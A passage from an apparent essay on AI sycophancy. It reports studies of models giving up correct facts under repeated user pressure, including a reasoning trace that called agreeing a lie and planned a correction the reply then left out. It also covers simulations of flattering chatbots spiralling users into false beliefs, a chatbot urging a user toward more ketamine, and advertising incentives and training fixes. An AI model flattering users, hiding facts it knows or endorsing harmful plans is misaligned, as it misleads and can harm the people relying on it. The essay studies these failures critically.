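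These totals could only rise, because each conversation ended at the first collapse. They show that short tests miss many failures, but not that concessions build on one another. GPT-5.6 Terra collapsed in 25 of 100 factual conversations during the first five turns, in 20 of the remaining 75 during the next five, and then in 8 of 55, 5 of 47 and 7 of 42, so its risk of collapse did not keep growing. Gemini's risk rose at first, from 51 of 100 conversations to 42 of the remaining 49. Comparing risk across turns is imperfect, because the questions on which a model is weakest drop out early.

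A weaker position followed 44.3 percent of the turns that used emotional appeals, compared with 20.0 percent for faulty logic and 21.6 percent for plain disagreement. The simulated user chose when to use each tactic, so timing may explain some of this difference.

Tang and colleagues also examined the written reasoning that some models produce before they reply. The correct fact still appeared there in 50 to 89 percent of the collapses examined, depending on the model and question type. In the traffic light conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning at the twelfth turn described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply contained none. This resembles slant more than error, since an editor who leaves out the old unemployment rate also has that figure in front of her.

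The simulated user was instructed never to concede, however good the reply. Most real people would be persuaded, change the subject or end the conversation. The experiment is therefore a stress test, although the people who persist for 25 turns may be the ones agreement harms most.

Shorter arguments can also change a model's position. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), models kept the same verdict through all five turns in only 31.5 percent of conversations. They moved from neutral to agreeing with a claim 76 times and from neutral to disagreeing 63 times. The researchers interpret this as models drifting from a balanced position towards the user's side.

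All these studies measure changes in the assistant, but a user's beliefs change too. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) mathematically models both the chatbot and the user. The simulated user reasons perfectly from the evidence she receives. She starts out undecided about a question such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round she voices an opinion, more often the one she finds more likely. The chatbot then mentions one of two relevant facts. Each fact has a 60 percent chance of supporting the truth and a 40 percent chance of pointing the other way.

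An impartial chatbot reports a fact chosen at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, inventing it if necessary. The user assumes the chatbot is impartial, so each report multiplies her odds for the belief it favours by 1.5. If she starts at even odds, twelve more reports for a false belief than against it would make her 99 percent sure of it.

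Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. The user almost never became 99 percent sure of the false belief with an impartial chatbot, but did so half the time with one that was always sycophantic. UNU's article calls the spiral "structurally guaranteed", which is too strong, because the same feedback made her confident of the truth in the other half of the conversations. A chatbot that invented facts at random misled her less often than a sycophantic one, so false information alone does not explain the effect.

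Banning invented facts reduced the problem but did not remove it. The reason is clearest for a chatbot that always flatters but mentions only true facts. If the user states the false belief, at least one of the two facts available to the chatbot will support it 64 percent of the time. If she states the truth, the chatbot has to mention a contrary fact only when both facts are contrary, which happens 16 percent of the time. The tipping point is therefore about 71 percent confidence in the false belief. Below that level, the chatbot's reports move her back towards the truth on average, and above it they move her further away. Starting from even odds, she passes the tipping point once she has heard three more facts for the false belief than against it.

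Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped. She estimated how sycophantic it was and became deluded less often, but she was still at increased risk when between 10 and 50 percent of its replies were sycophantic. Above that level, she could usually recognize the sycophancy. A chatbot that selected true facts misled her more often than one that made up false ones, probably because selection is harder to detect.

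Chandra and colleagues wrote the paper in response to cases like that of Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and he followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family. He continued even after he came to suspect that it was flattering him.

The simulations show that such a spiral doesn't require a foolish user, but they don't show how common it is. The simulated user learns about the question only from the assistant, while most people also have friends, newspapers and doctors. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment did not become less humble about their opinions, but a single belief had much less opportunity to grow in that experiment than in the simulations' hundred rounds on one question.

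## Revenue and outside checks on pleasing the user

A television station spends almost nothing when a viewer watches one more programme, and it gains a larger audience to sell. An AI company has to pay for computing power in every round of a conversation, so whether it gains from a user who talks to its assistant for a hundred rounds depends on who is paying and for what.

### What each kind of payment rewards

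A flat subscription brings in the same amount whether the subscriber sends ten messages or a thousand, so the company has no direct reason to prolong conversations. The most profitable subscribers renew every month and seldom ask anything. But people who never use a service will probably cancel it eventually, so the company still has a reason to watch how often subscribers return, and it gains from flattery if flattery makes them renew.

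Firms that build products on another company's model commonly pay by use. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this kind of pricing rewards continued interaction even when the user would be better off with less of it. But it also gives the paying firm a reason to prefer shorter answers. A shop that runs its customer service on another company's model pays for every unnecessary compliment, and can switch to a more concise model.

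Under a business contract, one person pays for the assistant and another uses it and might enjoy its flattery. An employer who buys an assistant for her accountants loses money if it approves faulty accounts, and she can test it before she renews. Of the four arrangements, this one rewards accuracy most directly, at least for work she can check. If she can't check the work, she may ask her staff whether they like the assistant instead.

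Advertising rewards some kinds of attention much more than others. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that most campaigns on ChatGPT now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as sales. Advertisers who pay for results give the company a reason to want conversations that end in a purchase, even short ones. Someone who asks two questions about espresso machines and then buys one is a better customer than someone who talks all night about his divorce, which may use a great deal of computing power, and never clicks on anything.

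### Newspapers that sell readers to advertisers

Ellman and Germano (2006), in *What Do the Papers Sell?*, modelled how advertisers, the second set of customers, affect the news. They assumed that all readers want accuracy, so any demand for slant comes from advertisers. News can make people less receptive to advertisements. For example, a report on the health effects of smoking harms every tobacco company, and one on animal testing may put readers off cosmetics.

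The simplest case has one newspaper, one sensitive topic and one kind of reader. Let r be the paper's accuracy on the topic, from 0 to 1, and s the value of full accuracy to the reader. Full accuracy also destroys a fraction t of an advertisement's value. If the paper has α advertisers and can charge each of them a share ρ of what the advertisement is worth, then

income per reader = sr + αρ(1 − tr).

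The first term is what the reader will pay, and the second is what advertisers will pay. Accuracy raises the total only if s is greater than αρt.

Suppose s is 1, t is 0.2 and ρ is 0.5. With 5 advertisers, full accuracy earns the newspaper 1 from the reader and loses it 0.5 in advertising, so it reports everything. With 20 advertisers, full accuracy would lose it 2 in advertising, so it drops the topic, even though no advertiser has asked it to.

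Competition can reverse this result, so that more advertising leads to more accurate reporting. When each reader brings in a lot of advertising money, rival papers compete harder for readers by cutting their prices. Once the price reaches zero, they can attract readers only by being more accurate.

Advertisers can undo the effect by threatening to leave any paper that reports too much. In 1997, the *Wall Street Journal* quoted a letter in which Chrysler required magazines and newspapers to warn it of any content that readers might find provocative. Ellman and Germano also describe how NBC lost its Coca-Cola contracts in 1970 after a documentary about the company's workers in Florida, and then stopped making documentaries on controversial domestic issues that involved important advertisers. In the model, advertisers never have to carry out their threats, because editors anticipate them. A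 lack of visible interference is therefore weak evidence that a paper is independent.

The benefit of competition depends on readers wanting accuracy. Ellman and Germano note that full accuracy in their model could instead stand for the bias that readers prefer. In that case, stronger competition would give readers more of that bias. If users like unwarranted agreement, companies with competing ad-funded assistants would have good reason to supply it.

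Advertisers and users may also want the same wrong answer. Suppose the café owner badly wants an expensive espresso machine. She and its manufacturer would both like the assistant to recommend buying it, and a reminder about the rent would disappoint them both. Her wishes then reinforce the advertiser's influence, whereas a reader who wants accuracy counteracts it.

### Which assistants carry advertising

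OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By 21 October, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) confirms that ads appear only on the free plan and on Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month in the United States. People on the free plan can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*. A broadcaster would have no reason to offer this option, since it saves nothing when people watch less.

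At the end of August, the advertisements were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, and ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. That is less than a dollar a year per user, compared with $96 for a year of Go. The average understates what a free user is worth, because most paying customers see no advertisements and many countries didn't have them yet. Even so, a user who starts to pay is worth much more to OpenAI than one who sees advertisements.

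Google puts advertisements in AI Mode, the part of its search engine that answers questions in prose. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google extended them to ten more countries in October, promised clear labels, and began showing them after follow-up questions in the United States. Google may also add advertisements to its Gemini app. *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026) describes a job listing that mentions advertisements based on users' conversations, though this is only evidence of a plan.

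Claude carries no advertising. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* rules out sponsored links beside conversations, advertisers' influence on answers, and product placements that users didn't ask for. Its example is a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertisers can look into stress, habits or a noisy bedroom, while one with advertisers must also consider whether it could sell the user something. Anthropic says it will explain its reasons if it ever has to revisit the policy.

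### What the companies promise

OpenAI set out its advertising rules in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026). Under these rules, advertisements do not influence answers, and the company labels them and keeps them separate. Advertisers never see conversations, and advertisements may not appear near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health or politics. OpenAI also promises, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

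Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a dedicated language model that uses several turns of conversation to infer what a user wants and then runs an auction among advertisers. Choosing an advertisement to suit a conversation is compatible with the promise about answers, provided that the advertisement does not influence what the assistant says.

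Outsiders can't easily check whether advertising influences an assistant's answers. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* objects that users cannot tell whether someone has subtly adjusted the answers to favour a product. OpenAI said in August that its measures of trust had "remained strong", but its announcement gave no figures. Researchers could ask about the same products on free and paid accounts, or compare answers about a company before and after it starts to advertise. The first test would miss any influence that affected every plan, and any difference it found might only mean that the two plans use different models.

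The promise about time spent covers only one kind of engagement. OpenAI could keep it and still choose whichever model brings people back most often, much as it did before the promise with the GPT-4o update it later withdrew.

Anthropic is more explicit, naming time spent and return visits as measures that can conflict with being helpful. It says the most useful conversation may be a short one, and that it wants to avoid AI that exploits users' emotions for engagement or revenue. Going without advertising removes one reason to please users, but Anthropic still sells subscriptions, and subscribers have to want to renew.

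Anthropic also predicts that advertising, once introduced, tends to spread through a product. OpenAI's advertising formats have multiplied. The first tests put advertisements below the answers. By October, users could also see them while waiting for an image, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), and the company plans formats it calls "more native". It is also working on "brand suitability", meaning whether an advertisement's surroundings suit the advertiser. An advertiser that can avoid individual awkward conversations has less need to threaten the whole service, as Chrysler did, but OpenAI then earns less from those conversations than from others. None of this shows that an advertiser has changed an answer.

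### Walls, codes and critics

Many newspapers don't let their advertising staff influence stories, and OpenAI has a similar rule about its assistant's answers. These rules give little protection against sycophancy, because the pressure to please comes from the audience. An editor who never meets an advertiser can still look up which columns readers liked. A comparable rule against sycophancy would restrict which user signals can be used to train an assistant.

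OpenAI's plans after the GPT-4o incident did not rule out training on thumbs ratings. OpenAI argued that the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It promised to give more weight to staff who test models by hand, and to let volunteers try some models early and comment directly. A company could also have staff read the thumbs-down ratings to look for faults, and not train on the thumbs-up ratings. Staff could then tell a wrong answer from an unwelcome one, such as the news that antibiotics don't cure colds.

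Newspapers also publish editorial codes. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, explicitly discouraged sycophancy when the company released the sycophantic update. OpenAI concluded that stating its goals "isn't enough on its own" without good tests of whether a model meets them. Anthropic uses its constitution to guide training and names genuine helpfulness as a core principle. A newspaper's code depends on reporters remembering it and being willing to cite it to their editor. A document that guides training might have a stronger effect because it helps shape the model that writes the answers. But it can also fail without anyone deciding to ignore it, so its effect has to be judged from those answers. Anthropic's own check, which found sycophancy in a quarter of conversations about relationships, is therefore more informative than the wording of its principles.

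Because an assistant's answers are private, tests before release have to catch many of the problems that critics point out in television. Outside researchers can test a finished model, but they can't see how much weight a company gave to users' ratings or what its live trials showed. Regulators and auditors could ask for this information. The most useful request would be for a comparison of two versions of the same model, one trained with users' ratings and one without.

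### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

Developers can also change the reward itself. Shapira and colleagues propose a correction for prompts in which the user makes a false claim:

corrected reward = r − λA.

Here r is the ordinary reward, A is 1 if the answer agrees with the false claim and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the penalty. They then worked out the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

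λ = max{0, (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀)}.

Here β is how hard training pushes towards high rewards, m₁ is the average of exp(βr) among agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average among correcting answers. This penalty produces the model closest to what ordinary training would produce while agreeing no more often than the base model.

In the earlier example, where raters preferred agreement 60:40, the formula gives a λ of 0.41. This cancels the advantage of agreeing answers, so agreement stays at 30 percent however strong the training is. In the example with a few excellent corrections, λ is 0.33 under gentle training. Under stronger training it is zero, because the training already favors the excellent corrections.

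The correction only prevents training from increasing the model's agreement with false claims, so a base model that agrees with 30 percent of them will go on doing so. A developer could set a larger penalty, but would then lose the guarantee that the correction disturbs the rest of the training as little as possible. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt also takes too much computation in practice. A single penalty for all prompts takes less, but it controls agreement only on average.

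The method also needs a way to know which claims are false and a reliable detector of agreement with them. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that this is the main difficulty. People often imply their opinions, and an answer can endorse one through the facts it includes. Training will also exploit any mistake that the detector makes consistently. If the detector catches "your plan is strong" but misses an answer that lists the café's advantages and leaves out the rent, the penalty would teach the assistant to slant by omission, as in "Turnaround in Sight".

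Shapira and colleagues didn't test their correction by training a model with it. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting a measure of agreement made the highest-scoring answers less sycophantic. It's still unclear whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one.

### Changing the raters or the question

A developer with better ratings would have less bias toward agreement to subtract. The annotators for Community Alignment showed almost no preference for inappropriate agreement, perhaps because they thought more about values than visitors to Chatbot Arena, who may simply pick the answer they like. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative raters and then rebalancing the data so that pressure to agree doesn't build up in cases that call for correction. They didn't train a model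 on rebalanced data, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Developers could also stop asking people to rate answers to their own prompts. Schulman suspects that this practice increases sycophancy, as do Shapira and colleagues. Stopping it might not help much if raters favour agreement because it seems kind, since people rating answers to someone else's prompts could favour it for the same reason.

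Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one widely available mode trained for long-term well-being, using people's later reports of regret or of progress towards a goal. Users could choose between a concierge who does what they say, a collaborator who thinks with them and a coach who challenges them. However, later reports are scarce and hard to trace to a particular answer. The mode would also be optional, so it might mostly attract people who already welcome criticism, and models already give those people less unwarranted agreement.

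### Asking the other people involved

A reporter who hears one side of a quarrel is supposed to call the other side before she publishes. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a rough equivalent for training AI. A model reads a user's account of a conflict and lists the other people the advice could affect. For a researcher who wants AI to write his conference reviews, these include his partner and the researchers whose papers he is reviewing. The model being trained then writes ten answers, some from those people's points of view.

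A frozen copy of the model next labels each answer as endorsing the user or pushing back, and predicts whether each person, including the user, would find that stance acceptable. Training favours answers that everyone is predicted to accept. The method needs neither human ratings nor a stronger model.

The team tested it on four kinds of request.

| Test | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
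| General requests for advice | Gap between the model's and humans' rates of endorsement, in percentage points | 17.8 | 8.0 |
| Statements of intent to cause harm | Plans endorsed | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Disputes that the user lost on a Reddit forum | User cleared of blame | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| The same dispute told by each side | Both sides cleared of blame | 62.9% | 26.6% |

The last test is closest to the café plan case, because the facts stay the same and only the narrator changes. Before training, the model told both parties in most disputes that they had done nothing wrong.

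The first two rows count only answers that took a clear position. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, took a clear position on 15.7 percent of the harmful plans before training and 85.5 percent afterwards. Much of the improvement therefore came from the model criticizing plans where it had previously avoided the issue.

Training a model to be neutral worked badly. When a user said he didn't love his girlfriend and had cheated on her, the neutral model's reply called his feelings valid and didn't mention the cheating. People often take such replies as approval.

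The people in this procedure are the model's own guesses, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues warn that they may be stereotypes. Imagining the other side can't turn up new facts the way a reporter's call to them can. The method should therefore help more when an assistant has ignored somebody's interests than when the user has left out part of the story.

### Warning labels

Companies could warn users about sycophantic answers instead of changing the answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lujain Ibrahim and others, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Labels that disclosed a model's sycophancy changed what people thought of the system but did not reliably reduce its effect on how right they felt in a quarrel or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

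Cheng and colleagues found much the same when they told people that a reply came from an AI. Readers can skip an advertisement because its label marks the part of the page that someone paid for, but a label about sycophancy covers the whole answer without showing which sentence is too flattering or which fact is missing. The café owner may well believe the warning and still not know that she should ask about the rent.

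### Disagreement for show

All these remedies can go too far. After training, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' model was more likely to blame people whom the Reddit forum had cleared, although it showed no such bias on disputes told from both sides. Telling a woman who leaves a cruel husband to consider his feelings is also bad advice. Anderson and colleagues point out that users have objected to coldness as well as flattery.

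Some measures of sycophancy can't detect this failure. An assistant that endorsed the right number of people's plans, chosen at random, could exactly match the human endorsement rate on general advice. One that challenged every claim would never agree inappropriately, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues count inappropriate pushback separately.

Even disagreement can please the user, because a few objections can easily make an assistant seem independent. An assistant might criticise the typeface on the café's menu, call the rest of the plan strong, and seem frank. The man who chose a tough persona may enjoy being contradicted as much as others enjoy praise. Anderson and colleagues want assistants to give a short reason for each objection, based on the user's own goals and the evidence, and to let the user overrule it. A reason is useful to the café owner because she can check it against her lease.
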